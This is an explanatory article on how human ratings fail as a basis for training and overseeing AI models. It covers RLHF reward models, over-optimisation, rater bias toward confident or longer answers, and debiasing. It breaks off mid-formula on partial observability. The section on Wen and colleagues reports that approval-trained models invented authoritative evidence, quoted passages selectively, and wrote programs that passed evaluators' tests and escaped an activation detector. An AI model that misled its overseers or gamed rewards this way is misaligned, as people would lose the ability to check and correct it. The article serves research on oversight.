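# How Human Ratings Fail as a Basis for Overseeing AI Models

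## How human ratings train and check AI models

Human ratings are people's judgments of an AI model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary contains an error, or whether a reply could help someone do harm. A rater may be an employee, a contractor, a volunteer, an outside expert, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these ratings to test their models and to train them to produce more of what raters liked. Such testing is part of oversight, which means finding out whether a model behaves as intended and correcting it when it does not.

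Developers train on ratings mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, and in RLHF that reward is a prediction of how highly people would rate an output. Developers need a prediction because training involves far more outputs than anyone could read. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually judge the trained model by human approval too, so failures in training and testing tend to coincide.

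### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can deduct a home office from her taxes. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater reads both and chooses A. Very little of the rater's judgment is recorded. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the record that its customers supply today as a prompt, a pair of responses, and a mark showing which one is preferred.

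Thousands of such records go into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are three to one, and the gap r_A − r_B must be ln 3, about 1.1, for the formula to fit. At 90%, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.2. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

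Training sets the reward model's scores by penalising bad predictions of raters' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 when a rater picks A and 1.39 when a rater picks B. If three in four raters pick A, this gap gives the lowest average penalty.

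The reward model thus records how often A wins, but not why. The gap is 1.1 whether three quarters of the raters noticed that B misstated the tax rule or three quarters liked A's tidy bullet points and nobody checked the rule. The model also doesn't record how strong a preference is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. The second kind averages 4 but loses 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit would score it about 0.4 below the first.

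In the last step, the chatbot answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read the answers. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same text.

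### Over-optimisation

The KL penalty is used because a reward model predicts human ratings imperfectly. If training optimises the predicted rating too strongly, that rating keeps rising while actual quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Casper and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, language models in RLHF often learn to output nonsense.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect. Collecting enough human labels was impractical, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. The experimenters trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised against those while tracking the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score rises to a peak and then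 falls, losing the whole gain by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem.

More ratings improve a model, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat training as using comparisons to pick a good answer from possible answers whose quality follows a bell curve. They prove that the gain over the starting model can here grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however far the developer lets the model drift from its starting point. Under that rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by roughly 11%. The rule closely fitted the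 results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena, a public voting site.

In both gold-model experiments, however, the labels came from a model whose scores were treated as the truth. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, but that noise was random. Real raters' errors are often systematic. If raters all favour confident answers, another hundred thousand comparisons would only teach the reward model that preference more exactly. The curves show the damage from having too few ratings but don't include the damage from these systematic errors.

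### Where the method came from

The standard form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a contractor needed three to five seconds per pair. An experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers already allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any given choice was random. Under that assumption, the 75% split above implies a gap of about 1.25 instead of 1.1, because some of the votes for B count as noise.

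OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of language tasks with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers, then ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The results made the method well known. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

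That project used different priorities for the ratings in training and in the final evaluations, which matters for oversight. During training, the team put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

### Measuring agreement between raters

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers often check ratings by measuring how often raters agree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Casper and colleagues found rates from 63% to 77% across three well-known projects, including agreement between raters and researchers.

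These percentages look better than they are, because two people clicking at random on A or B would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, the labelers' 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.226 / 0.5, or about 0.45, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. If two raters each mark 90% of outputs as harmless, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

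This uncertainty carries over to reward models trained on the ratings. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of labelers outside those groups 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. These figures measure agreement with labelers, not accuracy. Raters may agree because they share a misconception. When they disagree, some may be careless, or they may want different things from an answer, and kappa cannot distinguish between these causes.

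### A taxonomy of what goes wrong

Casper and colleagues group the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, in the reward model, in the trained model (the "policy"), or in training the last two together. They call a problem *tractable* if better methods within RLHF could address it, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. They list ten problems with human feedback.

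| Problem | Kind | Example or mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative raters and getting good work from them | Tractable | OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreement with its researchers |
| Raters with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Models may pander to those biases |
| Raters who poison the data | Tractable | A rater rewards harmful output whenever a trigger phrase appears |
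| Mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Pay per item gives raters a reason to cut corners |
| Raters who see only part of the situation | Tractable | A robot hand moved into the line of sight of an object, and raters could not tell that it was not reaching for it |
| Skewed choice of examples | Tractable | Rated conversations may not resemble real use |
| Tasks too hard to judge | Fundamental | Raters with unlimited time missed over half the critical errors in summaries |
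| Raters whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | Confident wrong answers can earn better ratings |
| Cost against quality | Fundamental | Long conversations are expensive to rate |
| Richness against efficiency | Fundamental | A comparison is quick but omits how much better the winner is |

Two of the fundamental problems attributed to the reward model also start with people. A single score cannot represent raters who want different things, and because current techniques treat disagreement as noise, the majority's preferences prevail. A reward model also learns what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them.

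A problem is "tractable" here if methods could address it, even if no company will pay for the remedy. Casper and colleagues expect cost to push companies towards shortcuts such as free data from users.

### Four routes to the developer

Some judgments come from the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, states that training may include data from employees' use of internal models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) likewise mentions datasets that come directly from its workforce. When employees do the rating, the developer writes the instructions and can ask raters what they meant.

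Users are a far larger source. Anthropic may train on a chat when the user gives feedback with the thumbs buttons or otherwise allows the use of their data, and Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps. A click on a thumbs button is a rating, though the chat itself is not. Users decide for themselves what to rate and by what standard.

A labour vendor can also recruit and pay the raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), the safety document released with the models, reports that "data work platforms" supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to data that "OpenAI and our vendors create". The developer may see only what the vendor passes on. How much this matters depends on the contract. Ouyang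 and colleagues got their labelers through intermediaries but trained them directly and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Finally, a public platform can gather votes from anyone who visits. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes Arena, one such platform, among its human evaluations. The platform, not the developer, decides who may vote, what voters see and which votes count.

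### What ratings are still for in 2026

Developers no longer depend on people for every reward. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a calculation is right. A language model can also replace the human rater, in which case it is called an LLM judge, and score an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Developers still use human ratings alongside these methods. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or models. The later system card describes crowd workers doing preference selection.

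There is less evidence for OpenAI. Its summary describes experienced professionals creating examples of real knowledge work, which does not necessarily involve rating. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not mention raters. Preference comparisons may well have been used in training Astra, but these documents do not establish that they were.

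The share of any model's training that depends on ratings is unknown. None of the three summaries gives the number of ratings used or the share of the reward based on them. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* examined 80 such summaries and found that vague and incomplete information was a general problem.

In testing, people still judge some of the questions that have no answer key. To assess chemical and biological weapons risk, Anthropic had panels of experts and non-experts probe the model and use standardised rubrics to score how much help it gave. The same system card includes automated biology tests and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), had already objected to the growing automation of an earlier Anthropic assessment, in which Claude did most of the evaluating.

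## Raters who score style and confidence above accuracy

A rater can see at once whether an answer is fluent and confident, but checking whether it is true takes one or more searches. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much this difference distorts ratings. The models they used are long obsolete, so their error rates should not be read as current. Their design still matters because they deliberately varied the tone of the answers and compared the raters' marks with a more careful count of errors.

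### The assertiveness experiment

Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some normally and others under one of four added instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction was to reply in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. The other two varied complexity, one by requiring short words, as if for a child, and the other by requiring long words and technical terms, as if from an expert.

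Three groups of crowdworkers on the research platform Prolific judged 1,500 answers. The first group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The second marked which of seven kinds of error each answer contained, including factual errors, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and misstating information from the prompt. This group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

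The table gives the share of answers with a factual error according to each side, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' marks | Researchers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' marks would have chosen the less accurate style. Complex language hardly changed how often the crowdworkers marked errors.

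The exact percentages are uncertain. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, the 12.5% for cautious answers represents only seven or eight errors. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them less room for error, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. But sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

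More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although the correlation can't establish which drives the other. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the switch hadn't made the statements any less true. A bad first impression had apparently affected their other ratings.

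### What later work found

The 2023 results left open whether raters reward confidence or punish doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that they punish doubt. It examined how often expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and uncertainty ("I think") appeared in the human-rated texts behind an open-source reward model. Raters showed no preference for added certainty and, if anything, slightly preferred plain statements. Uncertain wording appeared more often in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). This fits the earlier experiment, in which cautious answers got the worst overall scores and assertive ones did only slightly better than normal ones.

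In a test with trivia questions, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with explicit markers of confidence. A model trained on ratings that reward confidence can score higher by dropping phrases like "I think", without adding any claims of certainty, which makes the problem harder to spot.

The reward model favored plain wording over uncertain wording much more strongly than the raters had. It gave plain openings of answers an average score of 4.03 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the plain version would be preferred more than 99% of the time. A bare opening such as "I think it's" is an odd thing to score, so the number deserves little weight, but the contrast with the raters' slight preference is striking.

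*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch for other features of style. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like, while trying to keep the rest unchanged. They then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across all five features, the presence of the feature had a slightly negative correlation with human preference (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with a reward model's preference (0.36).

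Raters are therefore only partly to blame. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since an expert's answer is likely to contain more technical terms, but the reward model may learn to reward the terms themselves.

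### Averaging over errors

Raters who do look for errors may still apply a looser standard than the developer assumes. A summary counts as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, so one unsupported sentence should fail it. Most benchmarks, however, record only a yes-or-no label for each summary, not how the rater reached it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether raters apply the strict rule or pass a summary when most of it is supported.

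Five open-weight LLM judges marked each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). Each summary then received two scores: the minimum of its marks, which applies the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If raters follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum. If they go by overall impression, their labels should correlate at least as well with the mean.

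One mistaken 0 from a judge lowers the minimum to zero but moves the mean only a little, so unreliable judges could make the mean look better even if the raters were strict. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many mistakes the test can tolerate on each benchmark and compared the judges' marks with a person's on 492 sentences. Every judge passed, though the worst did so narrowly, disagreeing with the person on 28.6% of sentences where the limit was 32.2%.

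The mean did better than the minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two. With the most accurate judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. None of the correlations in the comparison reached 0.5, so neither rule explains the labels very well.

On AggreFact-Other, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five judges flagged, compared with 2% to 14% on the other benchmarks. A reviewer checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Some of these errors, especially in HaluEval, were stray website text that had leaked into the reference summaries, so AggreFact-Other is better evidence that human raters miss errors.

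### Why more ratings do not remove a shared bias

Buying more ratings would correct for raters' mistakes only if those mistakes were random. Suppose that, for the earlier question about deducting a home office, answer A is right but hedged and answer B is wrong but confident. One rater in five looks up the rule and chooses A, while the other four can't tell which answer is right.

If the four in five raters who don't check choose at random, A gets 20% of the votes from the checkers and 40% from the rest, for a total of 60%. If the rest favour the confident answer, B, and choose it three times in four, A gets 20% from the checkers and 20% from the rest, for a total of 40%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the right answer.

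| Raters | Non-checkers toss a coin | Non-checkers lean towards confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The same reversal happens in a reward model, where the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by 0.41 in the first case and B ahead by the same amount in the second. With 100 biased votes, the margin of error on A's 40% share is about ten points, so the developer can barely rule out a tie. With 10,000 votes, the margin falls to one point, and the wrong answer looks certain.

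Inter-rater agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). More checking would help. Once over a third of the raters look up the rule, a majority chooses A even if the other raters' preferences don't change. Time limits at a vendor would discourage checking.

Real raters share their biases only in part. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this case. If evaluators' biases have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ, the average over k evaluators has a bias variance of

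σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

This never falls below σ²ρ, however large k becomes. If ρ is 0.9, twelve evaluators cancel bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. The random noise in their average falls to 29% of a single evaluator's, so the panel's scores look much steadier but are nearly as biased as one evaluator's. The 0.9 is an assumption, and a real panel's correlation could be far lower.

Developers can cancel out a preference for whichever answer comes first by showing each pair in both orders, so that each answer gets the advantage once. This doesn't cancel out a preference for long or confident answers, because an answer's length and confidence don't change with its position.

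Other proposals account for rater bias statistically. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how likely a rater's choice is to match what the rater values. In a test with unreliable ratings, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labelling by people and AI together, tracks the chance that labels agree because they are right and the chance that they agree because of a shared bias. It uses both to decide whether to collect more evidence. Both methods require estimating when raters are unreliable, which is difficult.

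### Fatigue and working conditions

The circumstances in which people rate could also bias their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Raters at one vendor may work similar schedules and review similar distressing material, so their preferences could shift together.

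This is a hypothesis. The paper contains no measurements of raters, its numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how close they are to the real values. If strain affects 20% of ratings and raises the chance of choosing the more validating reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model would then give that reply a reward about 0.12 higher. Training can amplify this preference, because it multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

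Most of the evidence Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little on preference ranking. The most direct test would be to check whether raters more strongly prefer replies that validate the user as they see more distressing content, but only the companies and vendors hold the records needed. Their planned pilot study would measure emotional style in three versions of an open model. It could detect a change in style between training stages but could not show that tired or distressed raters caused it.

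*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem on a small scale. It followed three students who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Speed did not explain the decline, because the students sped up most before agreement fell.

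Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines spread the later batches over more days. Students who labelled at the same moment may have been sitting together, which would make the 0.98 less impressive. The study shows labels becoming less consistent, not raters all drifting in one direction, and it covers sentiment labels rather than preference comparisons.

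### Length bias and its corrections

Developers have worked harder to remove length bias than any other style bias. It is hard to correct for because longer answers are often better. In the 2023 experiments, raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Raters who averaged over errors would favor longer answers even more, because one false sentence is a third of a three-sentence summary but only a tenth of a ten-sentence one.

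In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards, and the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers then rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to make it longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such comparisons. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

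Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, so they attribute half the drop, 13.3 points, to length. That is about two thirds of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, with a 95% interval from 44% to 94%. They don't call all of this bias, since the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. Still, experienced professionals comparing work in their own field chose the weaker document more than half the time.

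The effect is smaller in some cases. *PIKA* (2025) reports that, across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the answers a reward model chose were on average only 7.5% longer than the ones it rejected. The model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The simplest correction subtracts points for length during training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that this penalty, and a similar term in a method that trains directly on preferences, shortened answers only to a limited extent. A correction can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths questions whose answers could be short or long and still be correct. An older model rewarded verbosity, while some of the best current ones penalised it.

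Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens (word pieces) to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who looked only at length and multiple choice would have called the correction a success. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model under pressure to be brief drops the hedges, and reward models score answers higher without them.

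Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and removes the trend. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a reward model has to compare, all four leading reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. In three of them, the link between reward and length was stronger than before the correction.

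Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordier, vaguer or more jargon-filled version loses. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a standard reward-model benchmark held steady, but most of the disagreement remained. The figures also come from a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of that kind can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

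In a review of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to establish that the bias was gone, and none had measured how confident the resulting answers were. The reviewers propose optimising against the corrected reward model and examining the resulting answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

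## Evaluators misled by a model trained on their approval

Raters who prefer confident answers will misjudge some outputs of any model. Training a model on their approval can make these misjudgments more frequent, because a wrong answer they approve earns the same reward as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would learn to produce such answers without anyone intending it, and found that they did. A later examination of the study's code has weakened part of the evidence.

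### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Each question offered the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and wrote an argument for it. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

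Both models were small even in 2024, with seven billion parameters each. They first learned to imitate human-written answers and programs. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, using two different rewards for the reading task and one for programming:

- a reward model trained on earlier human judgments of answers and arguments from the same reading task
- a reward model trained on votes from Arena, the public voting site
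- for programming, a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests

The programming rule imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves. The programs' true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' judgments.

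Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence to $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence.

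Evaluators had three minutes, but reading the 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

### What changed after training

The evaluators judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. Under all three rewards, their approval rose but accuracy hardly improved.

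| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on judgments from the same task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They had not done much better than chance before the training, so the reading results come from raters who could barely do the task in the time they had.

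Wen and colleagues calculated the last column using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Their sampling method implies that there were only about 100 of these per experiment. If each answer received one judgment, each rise has a margin of error of around 13 points. The rises are therefore probably not due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming experiment. The evaluators did not reduce their effort, using the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

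As a control, the researchers rewarded the same models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy went up, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve these models, and the flaws in the original rewards appear to have caused the problem.

### How wrong answers passed inspection

Before training, the reading model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. One defended option A at first and option B by the end, and others cited invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the model still invented evidence, such as economic statistics, but it was relevant and sounded authoritative. Its arguments were consistent throughout, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler. It also selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked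 the quotations.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the initial model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the initial model's program as incorrect. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but it had learned to handle the simple inputs that people tend to try.

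The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs were now good at passing. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the bad programs from the model's internal activations. A similar detector had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Their detector did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. One possible explanation is that the sabotaged model switched into a distinct mode when it wrote bad code, while the approval-trained model had learned only what kind of code gets accepted and had no internal signal that a particular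 program was wrong.

### The dispute over the setup

The result attracted attention because Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary. They contrasted it with earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately induced deception through prompts, training data or rewards designed to be exploited.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was not ordinary. They had planned to build on the experiment, and first reran the reading task with the Arena-based reward. Their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They traced this to two features of the code.

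First, the reward model never received the passage. It received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could judge how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the passage. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix table but doesn't discuss the omission in the main text. Second, the model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, it answered no for 86% to 89% of them. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so arguing more persuasively was almost the only way for the model to increase its reward.

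When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also changed the prompts, asking the model to reason before answering and the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

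To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But even without the passage, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped the decline, and the critics lacked the computing power to test which.

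The critics reran only one of the three experiments and recruited no human evaluators. This matters most for the version with the text withheld, which they counted as free of reward hacking because accuracy did not fall. The original claim requires only that approval rise while accuracy stays the same, and nobody tested whether the arguments from this run fooled people.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said the text was missing by design, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They pointed out that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that common training software cuts off long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. The critics had already noted that judges in the earlier studies that served as precedents also lacked the full passage but had other help,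 such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried rater will still catch some false claims about a passage, while a reward model without the passage can catch only those that sound implausible. But the evaluators in the final test had the passage, and the trained model's arguments still fooled them more often. The reading experiments are therefore evidence that a model trained against a judge who can't check its claims will also get better at fooling people who can check a little. They are poor evidence of how often this happens when a developer gives the model and the reward model the material they need.

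The programming experiment is less vulnerable to the critique because its reward was a plausible imitation of how people check code. However, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The experiment's main weakness is its small sample of ten evaluators. The rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

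The newest model that either group trained is Llama 3.1 8B, which was released in 2024 and is much smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model can get rewarded for correct answers more often, but its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Neither study can show which effect is larger. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

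### When the rater sees only part of what happened

The dispute is largely about how much a rater can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied that question mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They call a situation *partially observable* if the rater sees only some of what happened. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to research a topic online sees the answer but not the pages it read. Partial observability differs from a lack of time, because the rater could study what they saw for a week and still not know what had happened.

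Let s stand for everything that happened during a task, G(s) for its true value to the rater, and o for the part that the rater sees. Several different histories could have produced the same o. The rater assigns each a probability B(s | o) and values what they see at the average:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

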